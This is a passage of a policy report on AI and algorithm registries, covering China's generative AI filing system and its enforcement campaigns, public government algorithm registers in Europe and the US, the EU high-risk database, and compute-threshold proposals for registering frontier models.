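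Some parts of a filing are much easier to check than others. An official needs no knowledge of machine learning to type a forbidden question into a chatbot and read the answer, or to check whether a keyword listed as blocked really is. Companies write the test questions in their own filings and could tune a model to pass them, but officials with a test account can ask their own. Officials can also spot a dataset that should not be on the list of training data, but they would need access to the company's records or computers to find one it left out. The self-assessment has the same weakness as a clinical trial registry entry that nobody compares with the trial's protocol. The CAC can therefore probably judge fairly well what a chatbot will say about politics, but it is much less able to judge what data the model was trained on, or whether it has dangerous abilities that a few rounds of conversation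 do not bring out.

The number of filings also strains the CAC. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024, when 190 large models had completed the filing process, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to streamline it and cut companies' costs. By October 2026 the total was more than six times as high, and the CAC was accepting about three new filings every working day, each of which may have required several rounds of testing.

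App registration relieves some of this pressure, because officials test a model once and local offices only record the products built on it. But an app can behave quite differently from the model it uses, because its developer writes the standing instructions that the model follows and may supply documents for it to draw on. A company could build the homework chatbot on a filed model and instruct it to act as a child's best friend, without changing anything that officials tested. Pi and colleagues describe this kind of registration as mainly record-keeping, with no substantive approval beforehand, so officials may well not have tried the product in the form children will use.

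## Is China's registry complete, and has it led to enforcement?

The CAC regularly announces how many generative AI services have filed, but not how many were required to. It also runs clean-up campaigns that deal with thousands of AI products at a time, but does not disclose how many of those had failed to file. Researchers therefore have to infer both coverage and enforcement from other figures.

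### Looking for a denominator

In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 AI models in China, of which about 45%, or roughly 137, had filed, according to Bit Wise. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and had no duty to file any they didn't mean to put online. If none of those 60 had filed, the rate among the other 245 would be 56%. Some of those 245 were probably business tools or still in development, so coverage of services open to the public may have been higher still.

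That estimate is now two and a half years old, and later lists of models are harder to use. China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, which leaves 302 at the end of 2024. The number of filed services in July 2025 must therefore lie between 302 and 748, or between 20% and 50% of the 1,509 models. The two lists count different things, so this percentage is not a coverage rate. A model that a hospital uses only for its own staff counts as a released model but needs no filing, and one model can support several filed services.

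Lists of AI companies are also a poor measure of the registry's coverage. China Daily reported more than 5,100 Chinese AI enterprises, and four months later the algorithm registry held entries from 3,787 organisations. The ratio of 74% means little as a coverage rate because the two counts include different kinds of organisation. A shopping site may have to file its recommendation algorithm even though it isn't an AI company, while an AI company that makes factory robots may have nothing to file.

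App stores would provide a better list. Generative AI apps must display a filing or registration number, so a researcher could download a few hundred, note which ones show a number, and look each number up on the regulator's new search site. This would need no help from officials, but nobody seems to have published such a check. It would still miss websites, AI agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat).

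The regulator's own sweeps do reach those products. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of its latest campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Failure to file or register large models was first on the campaign's list of targeted problems, but the agency did not break down the total by offence.

The missing breakdown greatly affects any estimate of the registry's coverage. At the end of June the CAC's lists held 1,586 filed services and registered apps. If 1% of the 14,000 products should have been on those lists and were not, the lists covered about 92% of the products that the CAC knew should be there. If the share was 10%, coverage was about 53%. Both figures leave out unfiled services that the sweep did not find. The true share could also be lower than 1%, because many of the products were probably agents built on platforms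 that had already filed. The CAC presumably has the figures needed to narrow this range.

### What happens to a service that has not filed

The main penalty is that the service cannot lawfully launch. The CAC lists only successful filings, so blocked launches are hard to count, but the largest companies evidently take the requirement seriously. Apple Intelligence became available in the United States in October 2024. Merits & Tree records that it completed its Chinese filing in July 2026, on the same day as services from Samsung and five Chinese phone brands. The CAC may not have caused all of the delay, because Apple also needed a Chinese partner to supply a model. Still, if Apple has to wait for a filing, smaller companies can hardly expect to launch a well-known product without one.

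The fines for not filing are small. Under Article 31 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, officials first warn or publicly criticise the company and give it a deadline to file. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its content updates and fine it between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000 (about $14,000), unless a higher law sets its own penalty. The maximum is close to the FDA's single fine of $10,000, but the Chinese rule adds no daily fine. The 2023 generative AI measures set no fine of their own. They refer to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings and suspend the service. Losing access to the market is therefore a much greater threat to a company than the fine. Pi and colleagues add that, in extreme cases, the people responsible can face criminal liability.

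Local offices have also punished very small operators. In 2024 they penalised several websites for offering access to ChatGPT and similar services without authorisation, according to the technology news site Tech Edition. One operator, a studio in Chongqing, could not realistically have solved the problem by filing, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Cases like this are better evidence that the state can keep foreign chatbots out than that it can get Chinese companies to file.

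Most of the numbers come from the CAC's campaigns, which run for several months and combine many kinds of offence. The 2025 campaign was planned to last three months, and its first phase targeted illegal AI applications and unlabelled AI-generated content (Cao, *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse*, 2025). The campaign's targets included unregistered AI services, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gives the results of the first phase. The 2026 campaign, announced on 30 April, was also meant to check whether large models had registered (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) covers its second phase.

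| Campaign phase | Results announced | AI products, websites or apps dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised | Cases of failure to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | June 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | not disclosed |
| 2026, first | July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 | not disclosed |
| 2026, second | September 2026 | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | not disclosed |

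The CAC had already reported more than 6 million items in July, so the 5.61 million in the last row probably covers the second phase alone. The news outlet Yangcheng Pai, in *Regulator Presses Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Other Large Models to Rectify* (2026), describes it as the total since the campaign began.

The table's totals depend heavily on what local offices choose to count, so the fourfold increase between 2025 and 2026 may not mean that enforcement quadrupled. In June 2025 TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that the city's office had taken down about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts. If Shanghai and the national CAC counted in the same way, the city accounted for more than three quarters of the products and about 85% of the removed content in the national totals announced eight days later. Several large platforms have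 their headquarters in Shanghai, which may explain some of this. But the rest of China is unlikely to have had so few offending products, so other offices were probably searching less or counting differently.

The campaigns also rely on private companies. The China Media Project notes that the 2025 total included the platforms' own policing. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores have removed noncompliant apps and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing new ones. In July 2026 the CAC reported that Huawei had added a check on generative AI filings to its app store review. Xinhua reported that by September the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting of developers and were rechecking apps they had already listed.

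This is the third kind of enforcement described at the start, in which others act on the registry, and it is probably the most efficient kind China has. A few app stores control what most people can install on their phones, and a reviewer can check a filing number in a minute without knowing anything about machine learning. The journal editors had a similar advantage in 2005 because they already decided what to publish and only had to ask for a registration number.

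App registrations jumped after June 2026 as the stores were introducing their checks, which suggests that the checks pushed developers to register. But the number of AI apps was also growing for other reasons, so the checks may explain only part of the jump. The stores have no control over websites or most agents, and the apps that host mini-programs decide which ones to allow. The 3,500 products in the 2025 total included websites, agents and mini-programs.

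### Have filings exposed other violations?

To follow the 2021 policy guidance and punish violations found through filing, an official could begin with a company's self-assessment. If a food delivery company claims there that its dispatch system gives couriers extra time in bad weather, for example, an inspector could check the claim against a month of delivery records. Under Article 33 of the 2022 rules, a company that obtained its filing with false material can lose the filing and, in serious cases, be fined up to RMB 100,000.

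No publicly known penalty cites a self-assessment, declared mechanism or list of training data as evidence against the company that filed it.

If the registry has led to enforcement, the CAC's campaigns against harmful algorithms seem the most likely place to find it. Xie and colleagues explain that the 2022 rules ban unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or buying habits. In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a campaign that covered this kind of pricing, as well as delivery systems that push couriers to rush. The companies involved would have filed descriptions of these algorithms, so the agencies may well have consulted those descriptions. But complaints from customers and couriers would have been enough to start such a campaign, and the authorities have not publicly said that the filings played a part.

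In the cases where the detection method is known, officials detected violations from the product itself. In May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center found that 35 apps had collected personal data illegally, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The two apps named in the title are among China's best-known chatbots, so both would have needed to file. A filing must state whether a system takes in personal information, but the centre found the violations by examining apps on Tencent's app store. Officials can also detect labelling violations without a filing, because anyone can see whether a label is missing. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports inquiries, correction orders and warnings against three platforms.

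Filings may still be useful to investigators despite the lack of public cases. The CAC keeps them confidential and can make a company change a model before granting a filing number, so it may settle many problems without any penalty. An outsider would see only a later launch date. This might enforce the rules effectively, but it leaves no public record, so nobody outside the government can check whether officials found a problem in the documents or by asking the chatbot questions.

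The CAC's totals don't show which filings it has withdrawn. From the end of June to the end of October, the total rose from 988 filed services to 1,245, an increase of exactly the 257 that the agency added. Either no service lost or cancelled its filing in those four months, or the agency does not subtract the ones that did. The second is more likely, since the CAC describes the total as cumulative. If so, some of the 1,245 services may no longer exist.

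### Subsidies and later rules

Local governments also use the registry as a tool of industrial policy. Shenzhen offers up to RMB 1 million for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. The top payment is ten times the maximum fine for failing to file under the 2022 rules, so it gives companies there a much stronger financial reason to file than the fine does. Beijing's city government celebrates its total in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), which puts the capital's share of the country's filed large models at 30%.

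The subsidy probably improves coverage among small, legitimate start-ups, which might otherwise put off the paperwork, but it does nothing about operators who want to avoid notice. It also gives companies a reason to file trivial algorithms or split one product into several entries, which would lengthen the registry but give the regulator little useful information. Officials who take credit for a rising total may also be slow to refuse or remove entries, though there is no direct evidence of this.

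The registry also serves as a base for later rules. Once companies have accounts, named contacts and a habit of filing, the government can add a requirement without building a new system. Pi and colleagues call this "regulatory scaffolding". The authorities extended the registry to generative AI, and in 2025 they added the labelling of AI-generated content to the existing procedure. The rules on human-like companions that took effect in July 2026 followed the same pattern. According to Merits & Tree, they forbid companies to design companions that encourage dependence or deliberately blur the line between person and machine, or to exploit a user's age or illness. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included one companion service and three that run on phones.

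The companion rules depend on facts that a registry entry is unlikely to contain. A company can describe its safeguards against dependence when it files, but whether lonely users come to rely on the product becomes clear only after months of use. The registry helps officials identify which companies to question, but they still have to collect the evidence.

### Is the registry mainly a tool for controlling speech?

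Critics can make a strong case that China's registration system is an instrument of censorship. The duty to file depends on a service's power to shape public opinion or mobilise people, so the registry selects systems by their political reach and not by how dangerous they are. The official tests, the lists of blocked keywords and the requirement that chatbots reflect "core socialist values" all seem to concentrate on content. Officials report the success of their campaigns largely by the number of items removed. The system also lets the state question a chatbot before the public can use it, and delay the launch until it approves of the answers.

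Defenders can reply that officials ask about much more than politics. The self-assessment templates that Pi and colleagues describe require companies with recommendation and ranking algorithms to address bias, manipulation and users' control over what they see. The benchmark for generative AI is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. Its list of risks begins with content that violates core socialist values but also covers discrimination, commercial offences such as breaches of trade secrets, violations of people's privacy and reputation, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

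The reply is right about what the documents cover, and some enforcement is consistent with it. In September 2026 the CAC pressed ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to check their chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot) for content harmful to children, Yangcheng Pai reported. The penalties the CAC publicised that month concerned impersonation of public figures and sexually explicit AI agents, both of which many democracies would also want to act against.

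But a list of risks in a standard does not show how much weight officials give each one. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party and one that gives worse career advice to women both break the standard. A provincial office seems very unlikely to delay the second for as long as the first, and the CAC does not publish test results that could prove otherwise. Protecting users is therefore a real purpose of the system, but probably a secondary one. It is also hard to separate from censorship, because the same test account and the same power to withhold a number serve both. A government that copied the procedure to protect consumers would also acquire the means of censorship.

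### Effective gatekeeping is not effective oversight

China's registry works well for prominent services. Foreign phone makers went through it, the main app stores check for it, and a Chinese company with a reputation to protect has little hope of running a popular chatbot without a registration number. Coverage of small products is much less certain, given the thousands of products in each enforcement campaign, though the registry may not need to cover all of them to control what most people see.

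Safety oversight would also require officials to test for the harms that matter, monitor systems after launch, and reach dangerous systems that the public never uses. The evidence that they do this is weaker. The filing duty did not prevent Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan from taking users' data illegally, which a different agency discovered when both were already on the market. Developers do some of the safety work themselves. The CAC credits MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, with blocking attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software, but does not report testing whether the blocks work.

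The registry also leaves out whole classes of systems. A homework app with a few hundred users has to register, but the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, however capable the system is. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open model in the world, according to Merits & Tree. Moonshot needs a filing to offer it as a public chatbot. A company that downloads the model and runs it only for its own engineers doesn't need one, even if it uses the model to search for security flaws in other people's software.

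This makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads, because a system without an audience cannot spread anything. It makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent accidents or deliberate misuse, since some of the most serious risks come from what a model can do for a single skilled user. The CAC could extend the duty to cover capability as well as audience, and its record of adding to the registry suggests it could do so quickly. But the new entries would be useful only if its officials could test for dangerous abilities, and nothing they have published shows they can.

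## What have public registers of government algorithms achieved?

China's registry requires companies to describe their systems to a regulator, which publishes little of what it receives. Several democracies have instead tried registers in which government agencies publish descriptions of the algorithms they use, such as software that picks out benefit claims for a fraud check. Usually no outside body approves an entry or checks it later, so these registers depend on how candid the agencies are and on whether anyone uses what they publish.

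### From two city websites to national registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first public algorithm registers in September 2020, with voluntary participation. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted eight entries in the two registers the following year. Helsinki's five were mainly chatbots for city services. Amsterdam listed a parking control system that recognises objects in images, a program that sends complaints about public space to the right department, and a model that estimates how likely someone is to be letting a home to tourists illegally.

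The Netherlands opened a national Algorithm Register in December 2022. It grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, according to the monthly counts on its website. The number of affiliated organisations rose only from 471 to 513 over the same period, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that had already joined.

The British register uses a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The standard was voluntary from 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten registered tools in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. The requirement probably caused much of this growth, though departments were also using more algorithms. The requirement is government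 policy, not statute, and a department that ignores it can still launch its tool and faces no penalty.

The United States has the longest of these lists, an inventory of AI uses that federal agencies must keep. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, found 3,611 American records, 1,507 Dutch ones and 133 British ones. These totals don't reliably measure how much AI each government uses, because agencies differ in what they count as a system and how diligently they report. NASA, which makes few decisions about individual citizens, supplied 14.6% of the American records.

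### How many systems are missing?

As with clinical trials, finding the gaps in a register requires a second list. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, made one for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) by asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433, and only 5% of these, about 22, were in the national register.

The auditor's list included 167 experiments, which an agency might reasonably leave out of a public register. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the other 266, coverage would be about 8%. The true figure could be lower, because the organisations compiled the answers themselves and may have overlooked some systems.

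In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority reported that more than half of municipalities and more than three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered no algorithms (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025)). It asked for a legal duty to register them.

In July 2023 the government promised that all high-risk algorithms in central government would be in the register in 2025, according to *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the explanatory memorandum to a bill by the members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann. A later ministry timetable, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, set a narrower goal. By the end of 2025 the ministry would publish all its AI systems that count as high-risk under EU law and at least one other "impactful" algorithm. The rest of the impactful algorithms would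 follow by the end of 2026.

Das and Guha used another outside list, Public Sector Tech Watch, which collects examples of government AI from across Europe. They looked for matching names, web addresses and descriptions, then checked possible matches by hand.

| Country | Systems on the outside list | Also found in the national register | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
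| France | 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| Netherlands | 168 | 9 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 6 | 4.4% |

These shares are minimum estimates, because a system listed under two different names can be counted as missing. The lists also have different aims. About 41% of the systems on the European list were pilots, while 91% of the Dutch entries were in operation. Das and Guha therefore treat neither list as definitive and say low overlap may reflect different definitions. They are right that a single low figure proves little. In the Dutch case, however, the auditor's survey found a similarly low share by a different method, so different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

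### What the entries contain

Das and Guha compared the formats on 23 kinds of information. Every list included a system's name and the organisation responsible. Very few included the information a person harmed by a decision would need. Only the American inventory had a field for how to appeal, and only the American and Dutch lists had fields for risks. The French and Dutch lists had a field for the legal basis.

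The American inventory asked for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, more than any other list, but agencies filled in only 54.9% of these fields on average. Singapore asked for eight, and its entries contained all of them. Singapore therefore scores far higher on field completeness, although an average American entry contains between eleven and twelve kinds of information and a Singaporean entry contains only eight. A government could raise its completeness score by removing the difficult questions.

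Completed fields can also contain little information. British entries were more than 99% complete, but that figure does not measure whether the answers were useful or current. Pi and colleagues examined the outdated police entry for the domestic abuse tool mentioned earlier. It lists the tool's data sources and 46 risk factors, but contains only a promise of an impact assessment. The British guidance requires updates after "substantive" changes, but each organisation decides what is substantive.

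Risk assessments are the most common gap elsewhere too. The Dutch authority found that only 5% of registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, a German audit by Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), attributes that figure to an earlier interview study of the Dutch register. Dutch agencies are not required to carry out these assessments. The state secretary responsible, van Marum, wrote that the ministry recommends them, and promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether it would make them more binding.

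Germany has no federal register, so Peljto and colleagues turned a detailed proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing websites. They marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, absent or impossible for an outsider to judge.

One of the websites, the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), is by its own description the central transparency register for the federal administration. In May 2026 it described 115 active systems, all entered voluntarily. Its entries have fields for the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, but those fields were empty, without explanation, for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed. The other website, *Plattform Lernende Systeme*, lists 1,305 projects and publishes nothing about their risks, which is less surprising because it exists to promote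 AI research and industry.

The checklist is a crude measure, as Peljto and colleagues acknowledge. A missing agency logo counts as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment, so a website's overall score means little. The individual findings are more useful, especially the empty fields, which show that a government can design a suitable form and still learn nothing from it.

### Do harmless entries give false assurance?

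A month after the two city registers opened, the philosopher Floridi (2020) praised them in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* for presenting AI as a normal tool, much like a public utility. Floridi also argued that officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching.

Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on the Dutch government's use of technology, argued in a reply that because registration was voluntary, cities would list systems that nobody objected to. The eight entries included nothing on policing or welfare fraud detection, where algorithms had done the most harm. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after its tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

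Cath and Jansen add that even an honest city register would leave out a great deal, because it covers only the city's own systems. Amsterdam's entry on parking control did not mention the private companies that also drove scanning vehicles through the city. An entry on crowd monitoring did not mention that the police were testing facial recognition in the same places. A resident who read the register might conclude that the city's algorithms were few and harmless. Cath and Jansen call this "ethics theater", by analogy with airport checks that make passengers feel safe without making them safer. They also object that registering a system after a city has adopted it skips the question of whether the city should use it at all.

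Cath and Jansen's claim about selective listing has held up well. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people who run or use the Dutch registers, analysed 33 policy documents, and concluded that public organisations disclose selectively. The Court of Audit found that agencies have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. But Cath and Jansen also thought that sensitive systems were unlikely ever to appear, and some now have. Several British police forces have registered risk assessment tools, and the Dutch authority names the customs service and Amsterdam as leaders in registration.

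The claim that registers reassure people has less support. Neither side measured what residents believed before and after reading one. The watchdogs and oversight authorities that Nieuwenhuizen interviewed did not find the registers useful, so they do not seem to have been falsely reassured. If false assurance is a danger, it is more likely to affect politicians, who can point to a register as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

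The objection about timing is an objection to adopting AI without debate, and a register could help address it if agencies had to file before choosing a system. Cath and Jansen call registers a laudable first step and hope the experiment succeeds.

They also noticed a flaw that would be easier to fix. In 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage without explanation, including one on software that recognised people's gait to check whether they were keeping their distance during the pandemic. That entry's page was still online for anyone who had the address. ClinicalTrials.gov prevents this by keeping every earlier version of an entry. The same feature in Amsterdam's register would have shown that the city had withdrawn the entries, and a required field could have made it give its reasons.

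### The effect on officials

Nieuwenhuizen describes a potential "disciplining effect" on the civil servants who write the entries. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary, civil servants have to consider whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks before they can complete an entry. Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", of little use to the public but of some use to the organisations that fill them in.

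Staff at the Dutch competition regulator similarly told NL Digital Government, a government website, that the national register had prompted them to update and expand their internal list of algorithms. If other agencies did the same, the register may have improved government more than its thin entries suggest, because an agency has to know which algorithms it uses before it can control them.

The evidence for this effect is weak. It comes from officials' descriptions of their own work, partly on a website meant to promote the government's digital policy. Nobody has counted the systems that agencies changed or dropped while preparing an entry, and a public register would not normally list a system that an agency dropped before publishing the entry.

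Other evidence suggests that the effect is limited. For *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the country's ten largest municipalities for documents about how they used algorithms. Only Nijmegen answered within the legal limit of four weeks. Amsterdam supplied its documents late, despite its long experience of registration. Documents from the four cities that supplied them showed that officials could not always justify using an algorithm. The most invasive systems often targeted welfare recipients, teenagers and residents of poor neighbourhoods. If filling in a register entry reliably made officials think through such questions, Amsterdam at least should have had the answers ready.

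The effect on officials is consistent with the argument about false assurance, because a register could improve an agency's internal management while misleading the public. An internal inventory might bring the same benefit without misleading the public, but officials have more reason to write an entry carefully when they know outsiders will read it.

### Have registers led to challenges?

The best-known legal victory over a government algorithm came before the registers existed. A Dutch coalition that included civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued over SyRI, a system that profiled people to detect welfare fraud. In 2020 the court banned it, partly because it was not transparent enough and carried a risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021). The same article reports that broadcasters, not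 a register, discovered the profiling in at least 25 municipalities.

The SyRI ruling suggests that a government's silence about an algorithm can count against it in court. But the court was judging how the system treated people's rights, not whether it was registered. Where the law does not require registration, leaving a system off a register is not in itself unlawful, so a claimant has to find out about the system some other way and then show that it broke another rule.

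Critics have made some use of the British register. According to Pi and colleagues, Amnesty International UK drew on the register's entries for a 2025 report on police algorithms, which they treat as an example of how campaigners can use such data. But the register was only a starting point. Pi and colleagues had to rely on information published elsewhere to know that the domestic abuse tool was on hold, and nothing suggests that the tool's entry caused the pause.

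The bill by Six Dijkstra and Kathmann would give people affected by an algorithm a better chance to object. Agencies that use algorithms for risk profiling would have to test them for discrimination and publish the results in the national register, including which characteristics they tested. They would also have to mention the profiling in their letters to the people concerned. These letters would remedy a basic weakness of the present registers. Someone whose benefits have been stopped has no reason to search a list of 1,450 algorithms unless they already suspect that one was involved.

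### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes registration a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in eight sensitive areas such as education and access to essential services. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must register it in a new public database before selling it or putting it into use. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems.

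The Dutch authority argues that national registers will still be necessary, because the database is built mainly around products and leaves out simple algorithms that are not AI. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that 14 Dutch ministries identified 273 impactful algorithms, of which only 13, or about 5%, qualify as high-risk under the Act. The share is small mainly because the Act does not cover systems that follow rules written entirely by people. For example, a welfare office might select claimants for investigation with a points system that its staff drew up by hand. That system may discriminate as badly as one that learned its rules from data, but it does not belong in the database.

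Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only officials can read. Many of the uses that Cath and Jansen found missing from the city registers will therefore be recorded there. This is useful if a regulator inspects those systems, but it is of no direct use to journalists or the people affected.

A provider can also decide that a system used in one of the eight areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The 2024 text requires the provider to register even then. This rule is sensible because it puts the doubtful cases on the list, where a regulator can question them. Without it, a provider that wrongly exempted itself would look the same as one that had nothing to register. Providers may well be tempted to exempt themselves wrongly, since the Court of Audit found that Dutch agencies had an incentive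 to choose a low-risk label.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, as part of a package meant to reduce companies' paperwork. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems in the eight areas from August 2026 until December 2027 at the latest. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it expected the negotiations in 2026 to produce some amendments that would lighten the burden. When Peljto and colleagues did their audit that year, the database was still unavailable, so they could not test whether the German websites would be able to exchange data with it.

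## What would a frontier model registry record, and which laws already require one?

The EU's database sorts AI systems by use, such as marking exams or assessing asylum claims. This does not work for the most powerful general models, because one model can write a school essay, debug software and answer questions about viruses. Most lawmakers who want a list of these models therefore identify them by the amount of computation used in training, which can be measured before anyone knows how people will use them.

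### Compute thresholds

A developer trains a model by feeding it large amounts of text or other data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The number of additions and multiplications this takes is known as compute. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips, each of which completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they complete 8 × 10^18 a second, or about 6.9 × 10^25 in 100 days. The total passes 10^26 on day 145, and under New York's law the model then counts as a frontier model.

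Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and few companies can afford 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues consider tests of dangerous abilities a better measure in principle, but in 2024 they judged the existing tests inadequate. They instead used compute, model size and the amount of training data, which all tend to rise with a model's abilities.

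These substitutes go out of date because better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts more capable models. If the compute needed halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with 5 × 10^25, which would fall below a registry threshold of 10^26. McKernon and colleagues accept this and want the thresholds revised continually.

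They also suggest several thresholds at once, so that a model has to be registered if it meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words);
- it uses at least 10^12 active parameters when it runs;
- its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field, such as biology, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or demonstrably makes dangerous work in such a field easier for newcomers.

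In 2024 the first three conditions excluded every existing model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the third condition if more than about a third of its parameters are active at once. The fourth condition is probably the most outdated. Many ordinary models can now help a beginner find flaws in software, and 10^23 operations is a thousandth of the main threshold, so this condition could add many entries to a registry that McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep short.

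New York uses only the 10^26 threshold, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the first training run. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in later training is therefore covered, though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. The law does not cover a small firm that adjusts someone else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

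### Two versions of one proposal

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments register models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face at least removal from the registry.

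McKernon and colleagues worked out the details in a report a year later, in 2024. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is a fuller version of the same proposal and not independent support for it.

Its registry would hold much more than the American or Chinese public can read about most models today. An entry would give the company's details, the model's name and number of parameters, the compute used in initial and later training, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. The developer would also outline the model's architecture, hardware and security measures, list any components it had released for public download, and explain how it monitors the model after release.

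Developers would have to report the safety tests they had run, but the registry would not require any particular tests. McKernon and colleagues thought no standard test was good enough, and worried that the public would treat a pass on a weak test as proof of safety. Their position is reasonable, but it means that a company that runs few tests would have little to report.

A company would register a model before releasing it to the public, either directly or through an API. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, like the one for new drugs, which companies must register with the FDA before human trials begin. They rejected it for now because a developer cannot report final compute or capabilities during training, and because many experimental models never reach the public. But they concede that a model can do harm before release, for instance if it escapes control during testing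 or someone steals it. Registration at release also creates a problem familiar from clinical trials. By then the developer has seen its test results, so people using the registry cannot tell whether the developer changed or dropped a test that went badly.

### When is a model new?

Clinical trials have a start and an end, whereas developers revise models constantly. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. Requiring a full registry entry for each model would create too much paperwork for developers and regulators, but a registry that ignored revisions would soon describe models no longer in use, as China's may already do.

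McKernon and colleagues would let developers register related models as a family and give full details only for the most capable ones. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's best by, say, 20% in size, compute or training data. Otherwise the developer would just add its name. If the family's best model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a successor that took 2.3 × 10^26 (15% more) would need only its name added, but one that took 2.5 × 10^26 (25% more) would need a full entry. Two years after the first registration, any new model would have to start a new family.

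The 20% rule leaves a gap if each version is compared with the one before. A developer could raise compute by 19% four times, doubling it, without filing a new full entry. The proposal would also require developers to check their entries twice a year, which should catch this eventually, but measuring every increase from the last full entry would be simpler.

Developers would also be tempted to put everything in one family to save work. To discourage this, the proposal would hold every model in a family to the strictest requirement that applies to any of them. If one version needed stronger security because of its abilities, every other version in the family would need it too.

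### Reasons and objections

The main argument for a registry is that governments know only what AI companies choose to tell them. Hadfield and colleagues add that it is not democratically legitimate for companies alone to have this information, however careful they are. They expect a registry to help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and bans on biological weapons, and to build expertise in government. China's experience supports the claim about expertise, since its officials asked for much more in later filings than in the first ones.

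Hadfield and colleagues also argue that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide, because nearly everyone who complies will be harmless. This is less convincing, because officials would need another source of information to notice which developers had not registered.

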